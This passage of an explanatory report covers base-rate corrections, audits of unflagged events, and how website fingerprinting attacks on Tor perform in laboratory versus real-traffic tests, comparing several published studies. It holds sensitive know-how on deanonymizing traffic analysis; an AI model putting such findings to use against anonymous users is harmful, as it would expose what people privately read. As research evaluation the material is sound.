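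The odds formula corrects for rebalancing if π_train is the share after rebalancing, here 0.5. The correction is exact only if rebalancing leaves the distribution of features within each class unchanged. It is therefore approximate for SMOTE, whose blended attacks differ from real ones, and it fails if the developer keeps mainly the benign items that are hardest to classify.

Rebalancing also changes the meaning of a threshold. In a model trained on 50:50 data, the usual threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true attack probability of 0.1% on the example network. That threshold is right if a missed attack is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, so a developer who rebalances and keeps the default has assumed that ratio, perhaps without noticing.

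The opposite mistake is to adjust for the harm of misses twice. If a developer makes each malicious item count 500 times in training because a miss is 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should stay at 0.5. Also lowering it to 1/501 would flag events with only a 1 in 250,000 chance of being malicious.

### Auditing the events that raise no alarm

Finding the attacks that raised no alarm takes far more work than reviewing alarms. On the example network, only about one unflagged event in 9,900 is malicious. Analysts would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged events for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack, which would take 2,500 hours at 12 events an hour.

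Such a sample would contain three missed attacks on average. If analysts found exactly three, the 95% interval for the day's total of missed attacks would run from about 20 to 290, and the TPR could be anywhere from 76% to 98%. Reviewers are also likely to overlook some attacks. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people answer "negative" more readily when positives are rare. Using several reviewers helps less than expected because they tend to err in the same direction. A team could mix known attacks into the sample, which would make attacks less rare for reviewers and let the team measure how many they miss.

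Missed attacks often score just below the threshold, so an audit takes much less work if it samples high-scoring events more often. It corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each attack it finds as 1 divided by the probability of picking that event.

Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged events contain 80 of the day's 100 missed attacks, and the other 979,110 contain 20. Analysts review 2,000 from each group, which is one in five of the high scorers and about one in 490 of the rest. They find about 16 attacks among the high scorers, which scale up to 80. They usually find none among the rest, so the estimate stays at about 80. In about one audit in 25 they find one, which adds 490. The estimate averages 100 over many audits, but any single audit will be too low or far too high. Finding no attacks among the low scorers is also weak evidence that the group contains few, because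 2,000 clean events are compatible with nearly 1,500 missed attacks there, including any new kind of attack that the detector scores as harmless.

Pinterest samples this way every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) based each post's chance of selection on its views and a risk score, with a small minimum so that any post could be picked. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

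The researchers' simulation shows that relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring violations then carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

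A language model labels Pinterest's samples, so the audit also has a base-rate problem. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeler has an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. Among 30,000 unflagged events from the example network, a labeler with the same FPR would flag about 30 harmless events and at most three attacks, few enough that people could check them all in an afternoon.

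Rafe and Das (2026) did something similar in *Counting the Uncounted*, which estimates how many Texas crashes involved a pregnant person. A keyword search of 5,018,079 police reports found 6,840 candidates, and a classifier confirmed 5,333 of them. They then ran the classifier on 499,306 reports chosen at random from the rest, and people checked every one that it rated positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

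That is a base rate of 0.11%, close to the example network's, estimated to within about 3%. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen formula only to the 6,840 reports, most of which were positive, and not to all five million, where it would have been unstable. Their task was easier than a security audit in one respect, because police officers don't disguise a pregnancy in their reports. An attacker may try to fool the keyword search, the classifier and the analyst, and in this design no person would ever see an attack that got past both programs.

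## What happens when laboratory results are retested on real traffic?

Rafe and Das could check their classifier by having people read the police reports. Researchers who study website fingerprinting can rarely check real traffic this way, because it is encrypted and identifying its destination could expose the people who sent it. For years they tested classifiers almost entirely on visits they had made themselves. Several groups have since used real traffic, and their results disagree sharply.

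Most of this work concerns Tor, a network for anonymous browsing with millions of daily users. Tor sends each connection through three volunteer-run computers, or relays. The operator of the first relay, the guard, can tell who the user is but not which site they are visiting, while the operator of the last, the exit, can tell which site it is but not who is visiting. Data travels in cells of equal size, so someone watching near the user sees little more than the direction and timing of the cells. A trace is the record of one visit, and the classifier tries to match traces to monitored pages.

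### Closed and open worlds

The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* distinguishes closed-world tests from open-world tests. In a closed-world test, every trace comes from a page the classifier was trained on, and the classifier only has to identify which one. In an open-world test, users also visit other pages, and the classifier has to recognise those visits as unmonitored.

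The early successes of website fingerprinting were in closed worlds, where every visit is to a monitored page. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) says that the first attack on Tor identified only 3% of visits among 775 pages, but two later groups reported success rates above 90% among 100 pages, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. Closed-world tests can't produce the false positive that matters most in use, which is mistaking a visit to an unmonitored page for a visit to a monitored one.

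Real Tor users visit a very wide range of sites. In *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) recorded 13.9 million connections at exit relays over 13 weeks in 2023. The connections went to 1.14 million domains, 80% of which appeared only once. Among domains with at least 30 sizeable traces, the median domain accounted for 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 1% and 0.4% in two laboratory datasets. A classifier built to detect visits to one such domain would process about 2,000 other visits for each visit to it.

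### The critique of laboratory tests

Juarez and colleagues tested how well a classifier works when the user's circumstances differ from the attacker's. They cross-validated it on visits to 100 popular pages, all made under the same conditions. Then they trained it on those visits and tested it on new ones with one condition changed.

| Training condition | Test condition | Cross-validated accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
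|---|---|---|---|
| One page at a time | Second page starts loading half a second later | 77% | 10% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 | Tor Browser 2.4.7 | 76% | 16% |
| Network in Leuven | Network in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Network in Singapore | Network in New York | 76% | 69% |

In the two-page test, Juarez and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named either page. Accuracy also dropped below 50% in less than ten days as the pages changed. The small loss between Singapore and New York shows that a new location isn't always a problem. The machines in those two cities belonged to the same hosting company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network.

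They also trained a classifier on the 100 most popular sites and tested it on pages that three real people had visited. Out of 400 page loads per person, it named the right site 38, 56 and 3 times. It could not answer "none of these", so it was wrong on every visit to a site outside those 100.

Juarez and colleagues ran an open-world test with four monitored homepages and about 35,000 others. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. They then applied Axelsson's arithmetic under several assumptions about how often people visit the monitored pages.

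| Assumption | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 pages are equally popular | 0.013% | 0.4% |
| Four less popular homepages, at the rate in real browsing logs | 0.5% | 13% |
| Four very popular homepages, at the rate in real browsing logs | 3.5% | 53% |

The paper prints the middle result as 0.13%, but its formula gives 13%. The logs came from 80 people paid to work in a simulated office, so they may not resemble Tor users' browsing. Juarez and colleagues also tried rejecting the classifier's low-confidence answers, which removed over 63% of the false positives. If the TPR stayed the same, that would raise the lowest precision in the table only from 0.4% to about 1.1%.

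### Precision at a stated ratio

Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, proposed a measure that makes the assumed base rate explicit. It uses r, the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored one, so the base rate is 1 / (1 + r). The measure, called r-precision, is:

π_r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

Here π_r means precision at ratio r, not the base rate. WPR is the wrong-positive rate, the share of monitored visits that the classifier assigns to the wrong monitored page. As r grows, false positives become more common relative to correct answers, but wrong positives don't, because they come from monitored visits, as correct answers do. If WPR is zero, this is the ordinary precision formula.

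Wang used r = 1,000 as the hard case, which corresponds to monitoring 100 pages that each account for one visit in 100,000. At that ratio, the best existing classifier had a precision of 0.014. Wang raised precision to 0.78 by making classifiers reject doubtful matches, and accepted a recall as low as 0.2. The argument for accepting low recall is that people return to the same pages, so an attacker who misses most visits may still catch one eventually.

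With r held constant, precision did not fall as the number of unmonitored pages in a test grew, and it improved up to a point because the classifier had more examples to learn from. Some earlier researchers had found that performance fell as they added more of these pages, and concluded that the attack could not work at scale. Wang points out that they had raised r at the same time.

High precision at a large r is hard to establish. In Wang's example, a classifier with a TPR of 0.36 makes two false positives on 50,000 unmonitored visits. The formula gives a precision of 0.90 at r = 1,000, but after allowing for chance, Wang would report only that it is at least 0.70. The visits were all automated loads of popular homepages, so this lower bound doesn't account for how real browsing differs.

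### Training and testing on real visits

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, collected real traffic with correct labels by running an exit relay. The relay has to look up the address of each site a user requests, so its operator can label the traffic with the site's domain. They used each trace first to test the classifier and then to update it. In one week in July 2020, the relay handled 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites.

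Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) used real Tor traffic to test website fingerprinting, an attack that infers which site a user is visiting from patterns in encrypted traffic. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored five popular sites, below 80% with 25, and about 60% with roughly 100. They concluded that the attack is probably infeasible against more than a small set of sites.

Part of that decline may occur because the chance baseline is higher when an attacker monitors fewer sites. Average precision is more informative, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The text gives 0.82 for five popular sites and describes a quick drop for larger sets, while the graph's key lists 0.67 for five sites and 0.64 for 95.

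The evidence is clearer for less popular sites. Cherubin and colleagues also monitored a sample of sites with widely varying popularity, of which 307 appeared during the week. Overall accuracy was again about 60%, but the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites. One site had inflated the overall accuracy because it received over 15,000 visits and the classifier identified almost all of them correctly. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that these visits were Tor Browser checking for updates. Average precision for sets drawn from this sample never exceeded about 0.10.

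Another experiment compared real and automated training data. The classifier had to detect real visits to any of five monitored sites. Its average precision was 0.52 when trained on real visits and 0.03 when trained on automated ones. These results are for the most favourable of ten randomly chosen sets of sites. For some other sets, average precision was only 0.02 to 0.11 even with real training data.

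### The reply from a guard relay

In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) reached a much more worrying conclusion for Tor users. They collected over 800,000 traces, mostly at a guard relay they ran in Canada. The unmonitored traces came from real users, while the researchers generated the monitored ones with their own automated browsers, which repeatedly loaded about 100 chosen pages.

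The main test used classifiers trained on page loads from a computer in Australia and tested on loads from one in Canada. The real background traffic in the test data was a month newer than that in the training data. The best classifier, Deep Fingerprinting (DF), had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 at r = 10.

The table compares F1 at that ratio with results on a standard laboratory dataset and on a mixture of both computers' page loads.

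| Classifier | Laboratory dataset | Both computers in training and test | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.939 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.872 |
| k-FP | 0.825 | 0.942 | 0.430 |
| RF | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.046 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.009 |

RF and Holmes scored highest on the laboratory dataset but were nearly useless on a new network. Both rely on the timing of cells, which changes with a user's distance from the guard, while DF uses only the direction of cells. The problem doesn't show in the middle column because both networks appear in training, and random folds hide it in the same way.

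DF's result is good evidence that real background traffic alone doesn't defeat website fingerprinting. The result may be slightly optimistic because Shadbeh and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1, apparently on the test data.

### What if monitored visits are rarer?

At r = 10, one visit in 11 is to a monitored page. The published figures allow a rough calculation for when monitored visits are rarer. For every 1,000 monitored visits at r = 10, DF identifies 922 correctly and raises about 42 wrong alarms. If all 42 are false positives, the FPR is 0.42%. The paper also gives a precision of 0.987 at r = 1, which can be used to separate false positives from wrong positives. The FPR is then about 0.34% and the wrong-positive rate about 0.9%.

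| Other visits per monitored visit (r) | Precision if all errors are false positives | Precision with wrong positives separated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (published result) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100 (calculated) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 (calculated) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 (calculated) | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The calculation keeps the threshold fixed, but an attacker expecting rare visits would raise it. In a separate experiment, Shadbeh and colleagues trained DF on 20,000 real background traces and report a precision of about 0.80 at r = 100, with a recall of 0.90. With 2,000 traces, precision was 0.53. At r = 1,000, the error rates from the larger training set would give a precision of about 0.3, and the paper's graphs also show precision falling sharply at that ratio.

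DF could also run at an FPR of about 0.05%. At that setting, it misidentified or missed less than a quarter of the visits to most monitored pages. If its overall recall were 0.75, precision would be about 0.94 at r = 100 and 0.60 at r = 1,000, ignoring wrong positives.

The realistic ratio depends on who the attacker is watching. Someone who reads a monitored page every day might have an r of 10 or less. The paper implies a far higher figure for Tor users in general. Shadbeh and colleagues chose monitored pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, so that real users would rarely visit them and few such visits would end up in the unmonitored data by mistake. They estimate that at most one random visit in 10,000 would be to any of these pages, which makes r at least 9,999. At r = 9,999, the threshold behind the headline result would give a precision of 2% to 3%.

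These ratios also count only traffic that resembles a page load. Before the test, the researchers discarded about 99% of the connections at the guard, mostly because they carried too little data. This isn't a flaw, since an attacker could discard them too, but it means the resulting FPR can't validly be combined with a base rate calculated from all Tor connections.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

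The table compares Shadbeh and colleagues' design with the test behind Cherubin and colleagues' main results.

| | Cherubin and colleagues | Shadbeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored visits in training | Real users | Automated browsers |
| Monitored visits in the test | Real users | Automated browsers |
| Unmonitored visits | Real users | Real users |
| Where they recorded traffic | Exit relay | Guard relay |
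| What the classifier had to name | A site's domain | A particular page |

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons for the disagreement. One is that the earlier classifier trained on traffic from an exit but had to work at a guard, where the same visit looks slightly different. Cherubin and colleagues found that this mismatch reduced accuracy from 76% to 65% in a closed-world test with automated visits to 50 sites. In *CELLSHIFT*, Jansen (2026) cites a later estimate of a 17% loss in the median case and 93% in the worst. But the mismatch can't explain the main results of 2022, because Cherubin and colleagues trained and tested that classifier at the exit.

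The other two explanations are more plausible. A domain may contain thousands of different pages, so its traces vary much more than those of one page. Some sites also had as few as ten training traces, whereas Shadbeh and colleagues had about 200 for each page.

Their list omits a difference in the monitored test visits. Cherubin and colleagues had to detect visits by real people, who may open several pages on a site or leave before one finishes loading, whereas Shadbeh and colleagues had to detect visits by an automated browser that loaded one page at a time, after training on the same kind of browser. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that this is enough to demonstrate a threat, since some real visits will be just as clean. That is reasonable, but the recall of 0.922 then applies to clean visits, not to Tor users' visits in general.

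The design also resembles the Android dataset in which malicious and benign apps came from different stores. Every monitored trace came from an automated browser and every unmonitored one from a real user, so a classifier could reject background traffic partly by recognising that it came from real users. Such a classifier's FPR on real traffic would still be correct, but it would miss real visits to monitored pages. Shadbeh and colleagues trimmed the beginning and end of each trace to remove signs of automation. DF also did about as well on the laboratory dataset, where automated browsers produced both classes, so it doesn't need this shortcut to score highly. Neither the trimming nor the laboratory result rules the shortcut out, and the drop from 0.52 to 0.03 in Cherubin and colleagues' experiment is a reason to take it seriously, although their automated training set had only ten loads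 of each page.

A third group tested several classifiers on the exit traffic that Jansen and colleagues had collected, with real visits in both classes. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) reports that the best one had 50.3% precision at r = 1 and 36.3% at r = 5. If both figures come from the same threshold and use Wang's formula, about four-fifths of the errors at r = 1 were confusions between monitored sites, and precision at r = 10 would be about 27%. This is consistent with whole sites being much harder to identify than single pages. The test can't separate the effect of the labels from that of real users' behaviour, because both differ from the guard experiment.

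### What field tests still can't measure

Testing on real traffic measures the false positive rate on people's real visits, which no collection of homepages can provide. It doesn't measure recall on real visits to particular pages, because traffic at a guard doesn't reveal the destination and traffic at an exit reveals only the domain. Shadbeh and colleagues therefore propose comparing real and automated visits to monitored pages as the next step.

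Alarms are easier to check in a security operations centre than on Tor, where investigating one would mean finding out what an anonymous person was reading. The centre's analysts can investigate alarms, although they still have to decide whether the benign triggers described to Alahmadi and colleagues count as false alarms. Researchers testing language-model safeguards can also examine real prompts, as Tehabsim and colleagues did.

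Privacy also limits how far others can check the results. Cherubin and colleagues replaced site names with codes, then destroyed the key and the trained models, so nobody can now find out which sites were easy to identify. Shadbeh and colleagues say they can't determine which difference between the studies mattered most because the earlier data is unavailable. The background traces that Shadbeh and colleagues published don't show which connection each came from. This protects users but prevents anyone from checking whether a few users caused most of the false positives.

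Tests on real traces can still rely on laboratory assumptions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) points out that the exit dataset is already divided into separate visits, whereas someone watching a user's connection would see one continuous stream, often with several pages loading at once. Shadbeh and colleagues tried to reproduce this by ignoring the information that lets a guard separate visits, and DF's F1 fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. But they isolated the monitored visits using start and end times recorded by their own browsers, and an attacker would not have those times.

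Each field test also covers only a few relays for a limited time. Shadbeh and colleagues used one guard, and most of their results come from before Tor widely adopted Conflux, a feature that splits a user's traffic between two routes. When they repeated the test afterwards with a guard that saw only one route, DF's F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.379. Someone watching the user's internet connection would still see both routes, so the drop doesn't apply to every attacker. In another test, on a single network before Conflux was widely adopted, time alone reduced DF's recall from 0.95 to 0.58 within six months.
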